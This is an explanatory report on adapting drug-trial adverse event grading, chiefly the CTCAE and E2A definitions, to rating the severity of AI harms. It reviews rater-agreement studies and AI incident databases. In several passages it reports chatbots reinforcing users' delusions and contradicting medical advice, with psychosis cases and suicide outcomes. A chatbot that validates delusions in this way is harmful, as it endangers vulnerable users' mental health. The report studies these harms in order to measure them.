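# Using adverse event grading from drug trials to rate the severity of AI harms

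## What does drug safety record about a side effect, and why apply it to AI?

Drug safety, or pharmacovigilance, is the work of collecting and judging reports of harm in people who take medicines. For each report, doctors, drug companies and regulators record how severe the event was, whether it meets the regulatory test for urgent reporting, how likely it is that the drug caused it, and whether the drug's safety documents already describe it. In cancer trials, investigators grade severity from 1 to 5 using the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which lists event terms with written criteria for each grade. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) developed the first such criteria in 1982 and released the current version in 2025, according to its *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*. People who track harm from AI also rate severity, but they use many different scales, and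 some of them have proposed borrowing from drug safety.

### Four questions inside one

In an invented case, a woman of 29 spends most of each night for five weeks talking to a general-purpose chatbot. She comes to believe that it is passing messages to her from a dead relative. Her brother takes her to an emergency department, and the hospital admits her for nine days with psychosis.

Doctors do see patients like her. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at one US medical center and found 28 whose chatbot use had, according to their notes, worsened a psychosis. For 17 of them, it was a first episode. The study's design could not establish that the chatbots were the cause.

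Suppose someone who keeps a database of AI harms asks how severe the woman's case was. A single number could be the answer to any of four questions. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) gives the standard definitions that distinguish these questions. It is the US text of E2A, a guideline that drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted together.

*Severity* is a grade of how intense or harmful the event is. The asthma trial protocol *Magnesium in acute pediatric asthma in the emergency department (MAGICIAN)* adapts the general wording of the CTCAE into five grades: mild (1), moderate (2), severe (3), life-threatening (4) and death (5).

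*Seriousness* is a yes-or-no status that determines reporting duties. An event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires a hospital stay or prolongs one, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Doctors may add other important events on their own judgment, such as convulsions that never led to an admission. The guideline's own example of the difference from severity is a headache. A severe headache can flatten somebody for a day and still be of minor medical significance, so it is severe and not serious. The reverse happens as well. Suppose a hospital keeps a man in for one night because he felt faint after his first dose, finds nothing and sends him home. His symptoms were mild, yet the event is serious, because it required an inpatient stay. (The separation is not perfectly clean. The general wording of CTCAE grade 3 also mentions hospitalisation,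 and a rater who followed it literally would lift the fainting man from grade 1 to grade 3.)

A note in the guideline limits "life-threatening" to events in which the patient was at risk of death at the time. It excludes an event that "hypothetically might have caused death if it were more severe", a distinction that matters a good deal for AI.

*Causality* is how likely it is that the product caused the event, and a causality assessment is a structured judgment of that likelihood. In drug safety, an *adverse event* is any unfavourable occurrence after exposure to a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. It becomes an *adverse reaction* only when somebody judges that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. The woman's psychosis is an adverse event as soon as the hospital records it. Whether it is an adverse reaction to the chatbot depends on what else was going on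 in those five weeks. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. His diagnosis points to a substance as the cause, but that does not make his psychosis any less severe.

A single answer can also change a causality judgment. In *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, a case report about an antibiotic, the doctors scored the drug's role on a standard questionnaire and got 4 points, which means "possible". A different answer to the question of whether other drugs could explain the psychosis would have raised the score to 7, or "probable", without changing the severity of the patient's illness.

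*Expectedness* is whether the event's nature and severity match what the product's safety documents already describe, regardless of what a pharmacologist might have predicted. If the documents list hepatitis and a patient develops fulminant hepatitis, a far more dangerous form, the event is unexpected under the FDA guideline. It is hard to say which document would serve this purpose for a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's published estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That estimate describes the product's users, not a known reaction to the product, so it probably would not make the woman's psychosis "expected" in the drug sense.

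Reviewers make these judgments separately even when no drug is involved. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* used the CTCAE to grade severity, a World Health Organization scale to assess causality and E2A to determine seriousness.

### Incidents, near misses and tests

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares competing definitions of an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that the AI system caused harm or infringed rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) explains that the database's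 maintainers use "issue" for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

Under the OECD wording, the woman's admission is not an AI incident until somebody has decided that AI caused it. The database's wording requires only an allegation, so the database is closer to the drug-safety notion of an adverse event, which is recorded before anyone assesses whether the drug caused it. But the database also includes near misses, which have no *realised severity* (how bad the harm was), only *potential severity* (how bad it could plausibly have been). E2A's note on "life-threatening" excludes potential severity from seriousness.

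Researchers can rate only potential severity in an *AI evaluation*, a test in which they give a system set tasks or conversations and score its output. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit that put nine chatbots through 810 simulated conversations with invented users, some of them with psychosis. None of these users could be admitted to hospital, so the four questions need some reworking before they apply to AI evaluations.

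### What agreement statistics measure

If severity scores are to mean anything, two people who rate the same case should usually give it the same score. *Inter-rater agreement* is how far they do. Suppose that two raters sort the same 100 incidents into "severe" and "not severe":

| | Rater B: severe | Rater B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: severe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: not severe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
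| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 incidents out of 100. But each rater says "not severe" nine times in ten, and two people doing that at random would agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Kappa* is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The modest figure fits the table, where at least one rater called 15 incidents severe and both did so for only five.

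Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equal, even though grades of 3 and 4 are closer than grades of 1 and 5. Weighted versions of kappa correct for this. The *intraclass correlation* treats the ratings as numbers and measures the share of their total variation that comes from differences between the cases rather than from the raters and noise. If one rater always scores exactly one grade higher than the other, versions that measure consistency give a perfect result, but versions that measure absolute agreement do not. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can weight disagreements by their size. For the table above, it is 0.45, practically the same as kappa.

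Raw agreement percentages are still common. Bergson and colleagues report 86.1% agreement between raters who sorted patients into three groups: those whose chatbot use worsened a psychosis, those with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and those with neutral use. This is lower than the 90% in the table, but probably reflects better agreement after accounting for chance. If the figure covers the 73 patients in the final sample, and both raters used the three labels in the final proportions, chance agreement would be about 35% and kappa about 0.79.

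These statistics measure agreement between raters, not accuracy. Two raters who both believe that every psychiatric admission is life-threatening will agree perfectly and both be wrong, as will two raters who rely on the same mistaken news story. A higher kappa would not have made up for the lack of clinical validation, which Bergson and colleagues list as a limitation of their rating system.

### Who proposed the borrowing

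Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, coined the term *algorithmovigilance* for drug-style surveillance of algorithms. He recalled using it at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement*, and pointed to drug safety case reports (structured records of one suspected adverse reaction in one person) as a model. The Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) reports that he and colleagues were discussing it on a policy panel by December 2019. People usually cite his 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open* on a study of ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. In it, he defined the term broadly, as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care.

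The work began with equity and drifting performance, when nobody was yet asking how to grade a single injury. In the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí said the analogy with drugs is limited because algorithms vary more in how hospitals deploy them and who interacts with them. *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center has since put the idea into hospital software, holding nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts and building a monitoring platform.

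The fullest translation is by Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They draw five lessons:

- Keep evaluating after approval. Drug trials before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants and miss rare harms, so hospitals should likewise test AI systems on data from other periods, institutions and clinical settings.
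- Let anyone in contact with the system file a case report, patients included, and have it give the software version, the hardware, the data processing and the sequence of events.
- Standardise the vocabulary, as drug regulators have done with a shared dictionary of medical terms called MedDRA.
- Assess causality. Drug assessors look at what happens when the patient stops the drug (*dechallenge*) or restarts it (*rechallenge*). For AI, the proposed counterparts are attempts to reproduce the error and ablation studies, which test each component's part in it.
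- Publish the known adverse events with their frequency and seriousness, as drug documents do in bands from "very common" (at least 1 in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000).

They concede that AI differs from drugs in several ways. Many AI models reach users without standardised validation. How well a model works in a new hospital depends on workflows and other IT systems as well as on the patients. Developers can update software far more easily than a manufacturer can change a drug. Studying AI in health care requires access to patients' records, whereas drug safety studies can use anonymised data.

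None of the five lessons covers severity grading, and the article never mentions the CTCAE. It is also inconsistent about the distinction between severity and seriousness. Its summary table proposes a public database that users can filter by "severity", but the main text uses "seriousness" when describing the same database.

The case for applying drug safety methods to AI outside hospitals rests mostly on the poor state of AI incident records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) names pharmacovigilance among the fields where systematic monitoring has improved safety, and finds that AI lacks the institutions for consistent reporting. The risk and safety practitioners interviewed for the paper consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. They cannot learn this from news coverage. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric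 Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) traced 71 articles to 36 separate cases, and coded the type of outcome, its severity and the causal language as separate variables. Suicide death was the most common outcome. Of the 61 articles with complete coding for their main source of evidence, one relied mainly on police or medical documents. The review also had no *exposure denominator*, the number of users or conversations needed to turn its counts into rates.

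Policy writers also use the vocabulary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) has a section on "adverse event reporting" that cites the US system for vaccines, though it borrows only the reporting channel. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) goes further and includes a report form with a section on causality. Its tick-boxes sort causes into data, model, system and deployment context, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't record how likely it is that the AI caused the harm at all.

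### Has anyone adapted the CTCAE itself?

No one appears to have adapted adverse event grading from drug trials into a severity scale for AI harms in general. Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the open web found none, though they were not exhaustive. Some existing work borrows parts of the approach.

The closest proposal is in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention* (Angioni and Di Bello, 2026), which sorts "Cognitive Adverse Events" into four levels. These cover only what AI does to a clinician's reasoning. At level I, the clinician notices the distortion and corrects it. At level II, a decision changes but someone catches it before anyone acts on it. Level III is a relevant error or omission with potential or actual impact on the patient, and level IV is lasting dependence in a whole team. This has problems as a severity scale, because a missed diagnosis that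 killed the patient and one that did no damage would both be level III, and level IV describes an institution rather than an event. The definition also requires the interaction with the AI to have caused the change, so in drug safety terms these are adverse reactions, not adverse events.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, makes severity one of five axes and requires only that the outcome follow the interaction in time. *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) cites a scheme for human psychotherapy that uses all four drug safety judgments: severity, relatedness, seriousness and expectedness.

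Other researchers have borrowed scales from other parts of medicine. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the World Health Organization's five classes of harm, from none to death. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) drew on categories for medication errors and wrote *anchors*, observable criteria that define a level for one kind of harm. For example, advice to stop taking insulin scores 5, and advice to try a saline rinse scores 1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the scale most like the CTCAE in structure, with separate anchors for five levels of each of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to privacy. It adapted these anchors from earlier work on AI harm, not from drug safety.

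The CTCAE can be adapted to things other than drugs. *Incidence, characteristics and suggestions for prevention of adverse events*, a study of exercise sessions for children with cancer, redefined grade 1 as an interruption that forces a change to the exercise and kept grade 5 as death. Exercise experts judged separately whether the exercise had caused the event. Trial definitions have also been applied to a chatbot. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* tests a ChatGPT-based assistant that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy, and its protocol records adverse events and serious adverse events much as a drug trial would. The protocol assumes that the chatbot itself can do minimal harm, partly because it has no direct contact with the human body.

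## How does oncology grade a side effect, and do clinicians agree?

A clinician who grades a side effect with the CTCAE first finds the term for what happened to the patient, then picks the grade whose criteria the patient meets. Before the first version, clinicians used their own terms and grades, which made trials hard to compare, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. Ness (2025) reports in *CTCAE v.6*, a set of training slides for the cancer trials network SWOG, that the first version had 49 terms and the third, in 2003, had more than 900.

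### Finding the term and the grade

The National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) sorts its terms by body system. Each term has up to five grades and usually a short definition. Some also have a note about other terms to consider. The note for chest pain from the heart suggests considering a heart attack, and recording the final diagnosis once doctors know it. The note for aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow cannot make enough new blood cells, tells clinicians not to report the low cell counts as well. Without that rule, one illness could appear in a trial's results as three or four side effects.

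Every grade has a general meaning, and most terms then have more specific criteria of their own:

| Grade | General meaning (any one condition is enough) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild: no symptoms or mild ones; no treatment needed |
| 2 | Moderate: minimal, local or noninvasive treatment needed; limits instrumental activities of daily living |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening: hospital stay needed; disabling; limits self-care |
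| 4 | Life-threatening consequences; urgent treatment needed |
| 5 | Death related to the event |

Instrumental activities include cooking, shopping, using the telephone and managing money. Self-care means washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet and taking medicines. If pain has stopped a man from doing his own shopping but he can still wash and dress himself, the pain is grade 2. If it means he needs help in the shower, it is grade 3. These tests make little sense for a toddler, so version 6.0 adds a test for children based on how much the event affects normal activity for their age.

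The semicolons in the criteria mean "or". A patient who meets one condition has that grade, and a patient who meets conditions in several grades gets the highest. NCI's own example, fatigue, shows that this rule can give odd results. Fatigue "not relieved by rest" appears under both grade 2 and grade 3, so NCI confirms that a patient whose fatigue doesn't go away with rest is at grade 3, even if she can still look after herself. That leaves grade 2 for people whose fatigue does go away with rest but still keeps them from shopping or cooking. Oncologists probably don't all grade this way, so two of them could agree on a patient's symptoms and still give her different grades.

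At grade 5, "death related to the event" means that the event killed the patient, whether or not the drug caused the event.

### Measurements, treatments and loss of function

The criteria grade anaemia by the blood level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. A level below the normal range but no lower than 10 grams per decilitre (g/dL) is grade 1, a level below 10 but no lower than 8 is grade 2, and anything below 8 is at least grade 3. Two clinicians who read the same laboratory report have little room to disagree about which range applies.

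But "transfusion indicated" is also a condition for grade 3. If the patient at 9 g/dL has a weak heart and her doctor decides she needs blood, she moves up to grade 3 with no change in her haemoglobin. Grade 4 has no haemoglobin threshold, and its criteria are life-threatening consequences or a need for urgent treatment. The anaemia row therefore uses two kinds of anchor, a measurement and a treatment the patient needs.

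Loss of function, the remaining kind of anchor, matters most for events that nobody can measure, such as pain. It doesn't appear in the anaemia row. Pain in a lymph node is grade 2 if it is moderate or limits instrumental activities, and grade 3 if it is severe or limits self-care. Some terms offer a choice of anchors. For example, vital capacity, the amount of air that a person can breathe out after a full breath, reaches grade 2 when it falls below 75% of the predicted value or when it limits instrumental activities.

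Criteria based on treatment still depend on judgment, because "indicated" means that a doctor thinks the patient needs the treatment, and doctors differ. A few criteria depend on what the doctor actually did. An excess of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, becomes grade 3 when the patient is started on steroids, and diabetes becomes grade 3 when the patient is started on insulin or given a higher dose. Two equally ill patients can therefore get different grades because one hospital treats earlier than the other. An AI scale that graded incidents by how the developer responded would have the same weakness.

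Many terms lack some grades. Lymph node pain stops at grade 3 because the pain itself does not kill. Cardiac arrest has no mild form, so it starts at grade 4. Fever with a very low count of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, starts at grade 3. Most laboratory findings have no grade 5. The note on creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, indirectly explains why, since it states that clinicians should report grades 4 and 5 as kidney injury or kidney disease.

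When no term fits, the clinician can use "Other, specify", which exists for every body system. She names the event in two to four words and grades it by the general wording. NCI reserves this option for new and rare events, and it may return the report if its staff find a suitable term on the list. NCI's instructions for "Other, specify" define grade 4 as "life threatening or disabling", but the general wording of version 6.0 puts "disabling" under grade 3. A new side effect that left somebody permanently disabled but in no danger of dying could therefore get either grade, depending on which text the clinician followed.

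### The same blood test in two versions

A grade also depends on the edition of the criteria. Platelets are cell fragments that help blood clot. In the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) Version 5.0* (2017), a platelet count below 25,000 per cubic millimetre is grade 4, so a count of 20,000 is grade 4. Version 6.0 lowers the threshold to 10,000, so the same count is grade 3 unless it has life-threatening consequences or needs urgent treatment.

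Other blood tests moved further:

| Test result | Grade in version 5.0 | Grade in version 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin of 7.5 g/dL | 3 | 3 |
| Platelets at 20,000 per cubic millimetre | 4 | 3 |
| Neutrophils at 700 per cubic millimetre | 3 | 2 |
| Lymphocytes at 100 per cubic millimetre | 4 | 1 |
| Alkaline phosphatase at 750 units per litre (upper limit 147, normal before treatment) | 3 | 1 |

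The lymphocyte and alkaline phosphatase results come from quiz questions in Ness's slides. Version 6.0 has only one grade for a low count of lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell, and its only criterion is "present". Alkaline phosphatase is an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver trouble. Ness explains that a rise in it can now be graded no higher than 1 because, on its own, it has proved a poor guide to liver damage. The oncologist Hornstein, in *Same labs*, thinks the lower grades for blood counts reflect clinical practice better, but warns that small changes in thresholds can alter a trial's results.

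The new version is stricter in some cases. Many cancer patients have abnormal liver tests before their first dose, and both versions compare these patients' later results with that baseline instead of the normal range. But the steps between grades are now much smaller. For example, if the upper limit of normal for the liver enzyme ALT is 55, a patient who starts at 100 and rises to 220 has a grade 1 side effect in version 5.0, because the result is less than three times the baseline. In version 6.0 it is grade 3, because the result is more than twice the baseline.

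Version 6.0 also corrects a drafting error. Dennis and Fawcett (2026) point out in *CTCAE v6.0*, a conference paper on how statistical teams turn the criteria into software, that the old rule applied to any "abnormal" baseline, which literally included abnormally low ones. A patient with an unusually low starting value would have had her later results judged against that value. The new rule applies only to high baselines.

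Applying the grading criteria with software exposes gaps that a clinician would probably work around. Dennis and Fawcett give the example of a patient whose ALT was 280 before treatment, a little over five times the upper limit of normal (55), and then tripled to 840. Version 6.0 has no grade for that result. Grade 3 covers rises to between two and four times baseline, but only for patients who started at no more than five times the upper limit, and grade 4 starts above four times baseline. If the same patient's ALT had only doubled, it would be grade 2. Dennis and Fawcett suspect that the limit is a mistake, though they allow that such a high value may never occur. NCI issued a few corrections in January 2026 and expects to release version 7.0 between 2027 and 2030.

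Most of the other changes follow developments in treatment. Version 6.0 has new terms for the effects of immunotherapy on the nervous system, a reorganised section on the heart, and an entry for "brain fog". It drops the terms for fractures of the hip, ankle, wrist and spine. Ness stresses that clinicians have to consider symptoms as well as the level of lipase, a pancreatic enzyme.

Results from the two versions will coexist for years. NCI planned to use version 6.0 only in new studies, tentatively from July 2026, and not to convert older data. It has published a table that matches every term and grade in version 5.0 to one in version 6.0, but no such table can recover detail that the old grade left out. A patient with grade 4 platelets in version 5.0 might have had a count of 20,000 or of 5,000. Those counts now fall into different grades, and only the original count shows which new grade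 applies. AI incident records would have the same problem if a database kept only the grades and not the facts behind them.

### How well clinicians agree

The CTCAE is widely used, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether clinicians apply it consistently. In *Evaluating the use of the EORTC patient-reported outcome measures*, Wintner, Giesinger and colleagues (2020) noted that it had never been formally validated and that they knew of only two studies of its reliability. Cancer researchers had by then been using versions of it for almost forty years.

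*Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (Atkinson, Li and colleagues, 2012) compared the grades that different clinicians had given to the same patient for the same visit, using data from 393 people with cancer. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.46 for vomiting to 0.71 for neuropathy, or nerve damage. Researchers often call values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything higher excellent. Agreement may have been lowest for vomiting because patients mostly vomit at home, where clinicians can't see it. Clinicians have to ask about it, and two clinicians probably ask in different ways.

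Atkinson and colleagues concluded that agreement between clinicians was "moderate at best". Among patients with symptoms, they found that clinicians differed by two grades in 18% of cases for constipation, 15% for vomiting and 8% for nausea. Disagreements that large would probably change the patient's treatment.

Clinicians can also differ in which adverse events they detect. In *Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), four nurses and three physicians at a Chinese hospital assessed patients' symptoms with the CTCAE. The nurses detected more adverse events than the physicians. Their grades differed significantly only for fatigue, which is also the term with the overlapping criteria. A study that looks only at events already reported will miss differences in detection.

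Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*, radiotherapists graded images of skin reactions on a scale for redness. When they graded the same images again, 85% of them showed "good" or better agreement with their own earlier grades, but agreement between different radiotherapists was only "fair". They all saw the same images, so missing information can't explain the difference. Each radiotherapist probably had their own stable idea of where one grade ends and the next begins.

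### Do more specific criteria help?

The best evidence on this comes from newborn babies. Daily-activity tests are useless in a neonatal intensive care unit, so an international group of researchers, regulators, companies, nurses and parents wrote a separate scale. It has a generic table for any event and specific tables for 35 common ones. The generic table separates grade 2 from grade 3 by whether changes in care or behaviour are "minor" or "major". The table for apnoea, when a baby stops breathing, is much more concrete. Apnoea is grade 1 if it stops by itself, grade 2 if the baby starts breathing again after stimulation or a brief increase in oxygen, grade 3 if the baby needs a sustained increase in oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, and grade 4 if the baby needs a breathing tube.

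*Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* (Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues, 2023) tested the scale in four hospitals in Belgium, Canada, Japan and the United States. Two observers in each hospital independently graded 30 events using the general wording of the CTCAE. They then took a 30-minute training module and graded 30 new events with the neonatal scale. All the observers could examine the babies and read their full records.

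Overall, the new scale hardly helped. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.69, and the share of events on which the two observers chose exactly the same grade rose from 56% to 63%. The average hides a large split, however:

| Events | Correlation, CTCAE wording | Correlation, neonatal scale | Exact agreement, CTCAE wording | Exact agreement, neonatal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a specific table | 0.65 | 0.80 | 59% | 66% |
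| Generic table only | 0.70 | 0.32 | 49% | 56% |
| All | 0.66 | 0.69 | 56% | 63% |

For events with their own table, agreement became excellent. Exact matches rose by only a few points, so the gain probably came mostly from fewer large disagreements. For the other events, the correlation fell sharply even though exact matches became slightly more common. Salaets and colleagues attribute this to more cases in which the observers were two grades apart. Each phase had only 34 or 35 of these other events, and the events differed between phases. An intraclass correlation also falls when the cases are more alike in severity, so a different mix of babies may account for part of the drop.

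The 0.80 may overstate agreement between clinicians who don't work together, because each pair of observers came from the same unit, and colleagues who discuss patients every day tend to develop the same intuitions. The study did not compare observers in Leuven with observers in Kansas City. Still, its general lesson seems sound for AI too. The general wording of the five grades is the easiest part of the CTCAE to copy but probably the least useful, because the gain in consistency came from tables for particular events. Somebody would have to write such tables for each kind of AI harm.

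Adding tables creates a new problem, because raters have to choose between them. Lewis, Terrin and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-rater reliability of the neonatal adverse event severity scale*, had tested the same scale on paper records. Twelve reviewers each graded 20 of 60 events from a trial of a lung treatment in premature babies, so four people graded every event. The intraclass correlation was 0.63. All four reviewers chose the same grade for only 11 events, and they split across three grades for seven.

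Ten of the 12 reviewers used an unexpected table at least once. For example, the scale had no table for pneumonia, and some reviewers used the sepsis table instead of the generic one. For a heart defect, one reviewer used the table for "respiratory insufficiency". The correlation was 0.63 when all four reviewers had used the same table and 0.56 when they hadn't, but the samples were too small to conclude much from the difference.

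Unlike the radiotherapists, these reviewers were not consistently strict or lenient. Differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in grades, so adjusting the scores of harsh raters would do little to reduce disagreement. Another 34% of the variation was unexplained. Missing information caused some of the disagreement. The forms for non-serious events often gave one line to each event and left out the treatment and the baby's behaviour, which the criteria require. But agreement was better for the non-serious events (0.72) than for the serious ones (0.55), whose forms were much fuller. Lewis and colleagues suggest that more detail gives reviewers more to interpret. They propose building the criteria into the form, so that the person at the bedside has to record, for example, which changes in breathing support the baby needed.

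This matters for AI incidents because their reviewers also usually work from written accounts. Salaets and colleagues expect raters to agree most when a structured form gives them all the same facts, including every fact the criteria require.

Another way to make criteria more specific is to turn them into a procedure. Speech-language pathologists at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston use a scale called DIGEST to grade swallowing problems from X-ray video. They score how far food or liquid enters the airway and how much stays behind in the throat, and a decision tree combines the two scores into a grade from 0 to 4 that matches the CTCAE's levels. In *Expanding the Evidence-base for Clinician-Graded Dysphagia*, Manduchi, Warneke and colleagues (2026) took the grades that 19 clinicians had given 386 patients in routine care and had five trained research raters grade the same videos without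 seeing the clinicians' grades.

Weighted kappa was 0.70 for the overall grade, 0.71 for the airway score and 0.68 for the residue score. The lowest was 0.55, for residue in patients with thyroid and other endocrine cancers. These are good figures for grades from a busy clinic, although the raters had an advantage few others have, because the video contains nearly everything they need. The grades correlated well with a detailed score of how the throat was working (0.78), but only weakly with how patients rated their own swallowing (−0.36, negative because a high score on the patients' questionnaire means good swallowing). Experts can therefore agree closely about the video without learning much about how hard it is for the patient to eat.

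### What patients report

NCI has a version of the criteria, called PRO-CTCAE, that patients fill in themselves. They answer up to three short questions about each symptom, such as how often they had it, how bad it was and how much it interfered with their daily life. Patients don't assign a grade, but researchers can use a published table to convert the answers into a single grade and compare it with the clinician's.

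Clinicians and patients tend to disagree more about symptoms that only the patient can perceive. *The Japanese version of the National Cancer Institute's patient-reported outcomes version* examined cases where clinicians had recorded no sign of a given symptom. When clinicians had recorded no vomiting, 90% of patients also reported none. The figure was 48% for pain and 39% for anxiety.

In *The Effect of Collaborative Reviews of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes*, 181 patients recorded their symptoms electronically for 90 days and reviewed a random selection of them with their physician every three weeks. One comparison of patients' and physicians' grades gave a kappa of only 0.24. *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, a study of routine care, also found moderate agreement at best, though disagreements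 over events of grade 3 or higher were rare. At lower grades, physicians tended to downgrade symptoms that the patients' answers put at grade 2, and they sometimes raised milder ones to grade 2.

Patients know their own pain and anxiety best, but their ratings are not perfectly consistent, so when a patient and a clinician disagree, the clinician is not always the one in error. When the Japanese patients answered the same questions on two consecutive days, the average intraclass correlation was 0.63, about the same as between two clinicians. Some of the variation must be real change overnight. *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score* found that a patient's average across many symptoms is more stable than an average across a few, which helps when comparing two treatments but not when grading one event.

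In a large trial for the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians agree more when they can see the patient's questionnaire answers (*Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*). The trial enrolled more than 1,000 patients at 11 hospitals in ten countries, according to Oncology Central's *Patient-reported outcomes data enhances how cancer treatment toxicities are evaluated*. Each patient filled in the questionnaire on a tablet. Two clinicians then saw the patient on the same day and independently graded 17 symptoms with the CTCAE. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the clinicians had the answers on the screen next to the criteria. The clinicians got no special training because the researchers wanted ordinary conditions.

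The EORTC's *New international study shows access to PRO data improves consistency of evaluation* (2026) reports that agreement improved for 13 of the 17 symptoms when clinicians saw patients' answers. It improved most for psychological and cognitive symptoms such as anxiety, depression, irritability and poor memory. Agreement did not differ significantly for pain, rash or nerve damage. For diarrhoea, it was slightly but significantly better among clinicians who had not seen the answers.

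Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because two clinicians who have just read the same answer will tend to give similar grades even if the patient ticked the wrong box, and there is no gold standard to check the grades against. For anxiety, though, it is hard to think of better evidence than the patient's own answer, and the clinicians who didn't see it probably missed real symptoms. The trial's plan also excluded people with a psychiatric diagnosis, so the result may not carry over to them, which would limit its use for rating harm from chatbots.

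### Rewriting an ambiguous criterion

Sometimes the criteria themselves are flawed, and specialists have to rewrite them. They did this for eye damage in I-SPY 2, a trial that gives experimental drugs to people with high-risk early breast cancer before surgery. Some of the drugs were antibody-drug conjugates, in which an antibody carries a toxic drug to the tumour. These can harm the surface of the eye. The patients had a good chance of a cure, so the oncologists were especially worried that treatment would make them lose their sight.

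*New grading scale improves eye safety monitoring in cancer drug trials* (Myshko, 2025) reports that version 5.0 of the CTCAE gave oncologists little help with eye side effects. The version 5.0 criteria mixed signs, which a doctor can observe, with symptoms, which the patient feels. There was no consensus on what counted as grade 2 keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, or on when keratitis had completely resolved. Oncologists classified the same problems inconsistently and were unsure how to adjust the dose.

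In February 2023 a research centre backed by the FDA brought together oncologists and ophthalmologists from 11 academic centres. They replaced the old criteria with six scales, one each for sharpness of vision, eye symptoms, the cornea, the white of the eye and its lining, the front chamber, and the retina and back of the eye. A patient with a damaged cornea but no symptoms now gets separate grades for the cornea and for symptoms, instead of one grade covering both. The group also added dosing advice for each situation and photographs of typical cases, which oncologists can compare with a patient's eye instead of interpreting an adjective.

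I-SPY 2 adopted the scales in June 2023. The researchers report no irreversible eye damage under the new dosing advice. Myshko gives no figures on inter-rater agreement, so the case for the new scales rests on their clearer wording and the experience of the trial's doctors. The radiotherapists' results show that people can disagree even when looking at the same photograph, which is a reason to measure agreement on the new scales.

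## How is the severity of AI incidents rated now, and how consistently?

Two large public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, had no severity field when Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared them in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. The paper proposes four severity levels for failures in telecoms, power and similar networks, from "low" for brief slowdowns to "critical" for nationwide outages. It defines the levels only by examples, without a figure for how long an outage lasts or how many customers it affects. Regional outages are "moderate" and "major service degradation" is "high", so an engineer could defend either grade for a two-day loss of the phone network across a whole region.

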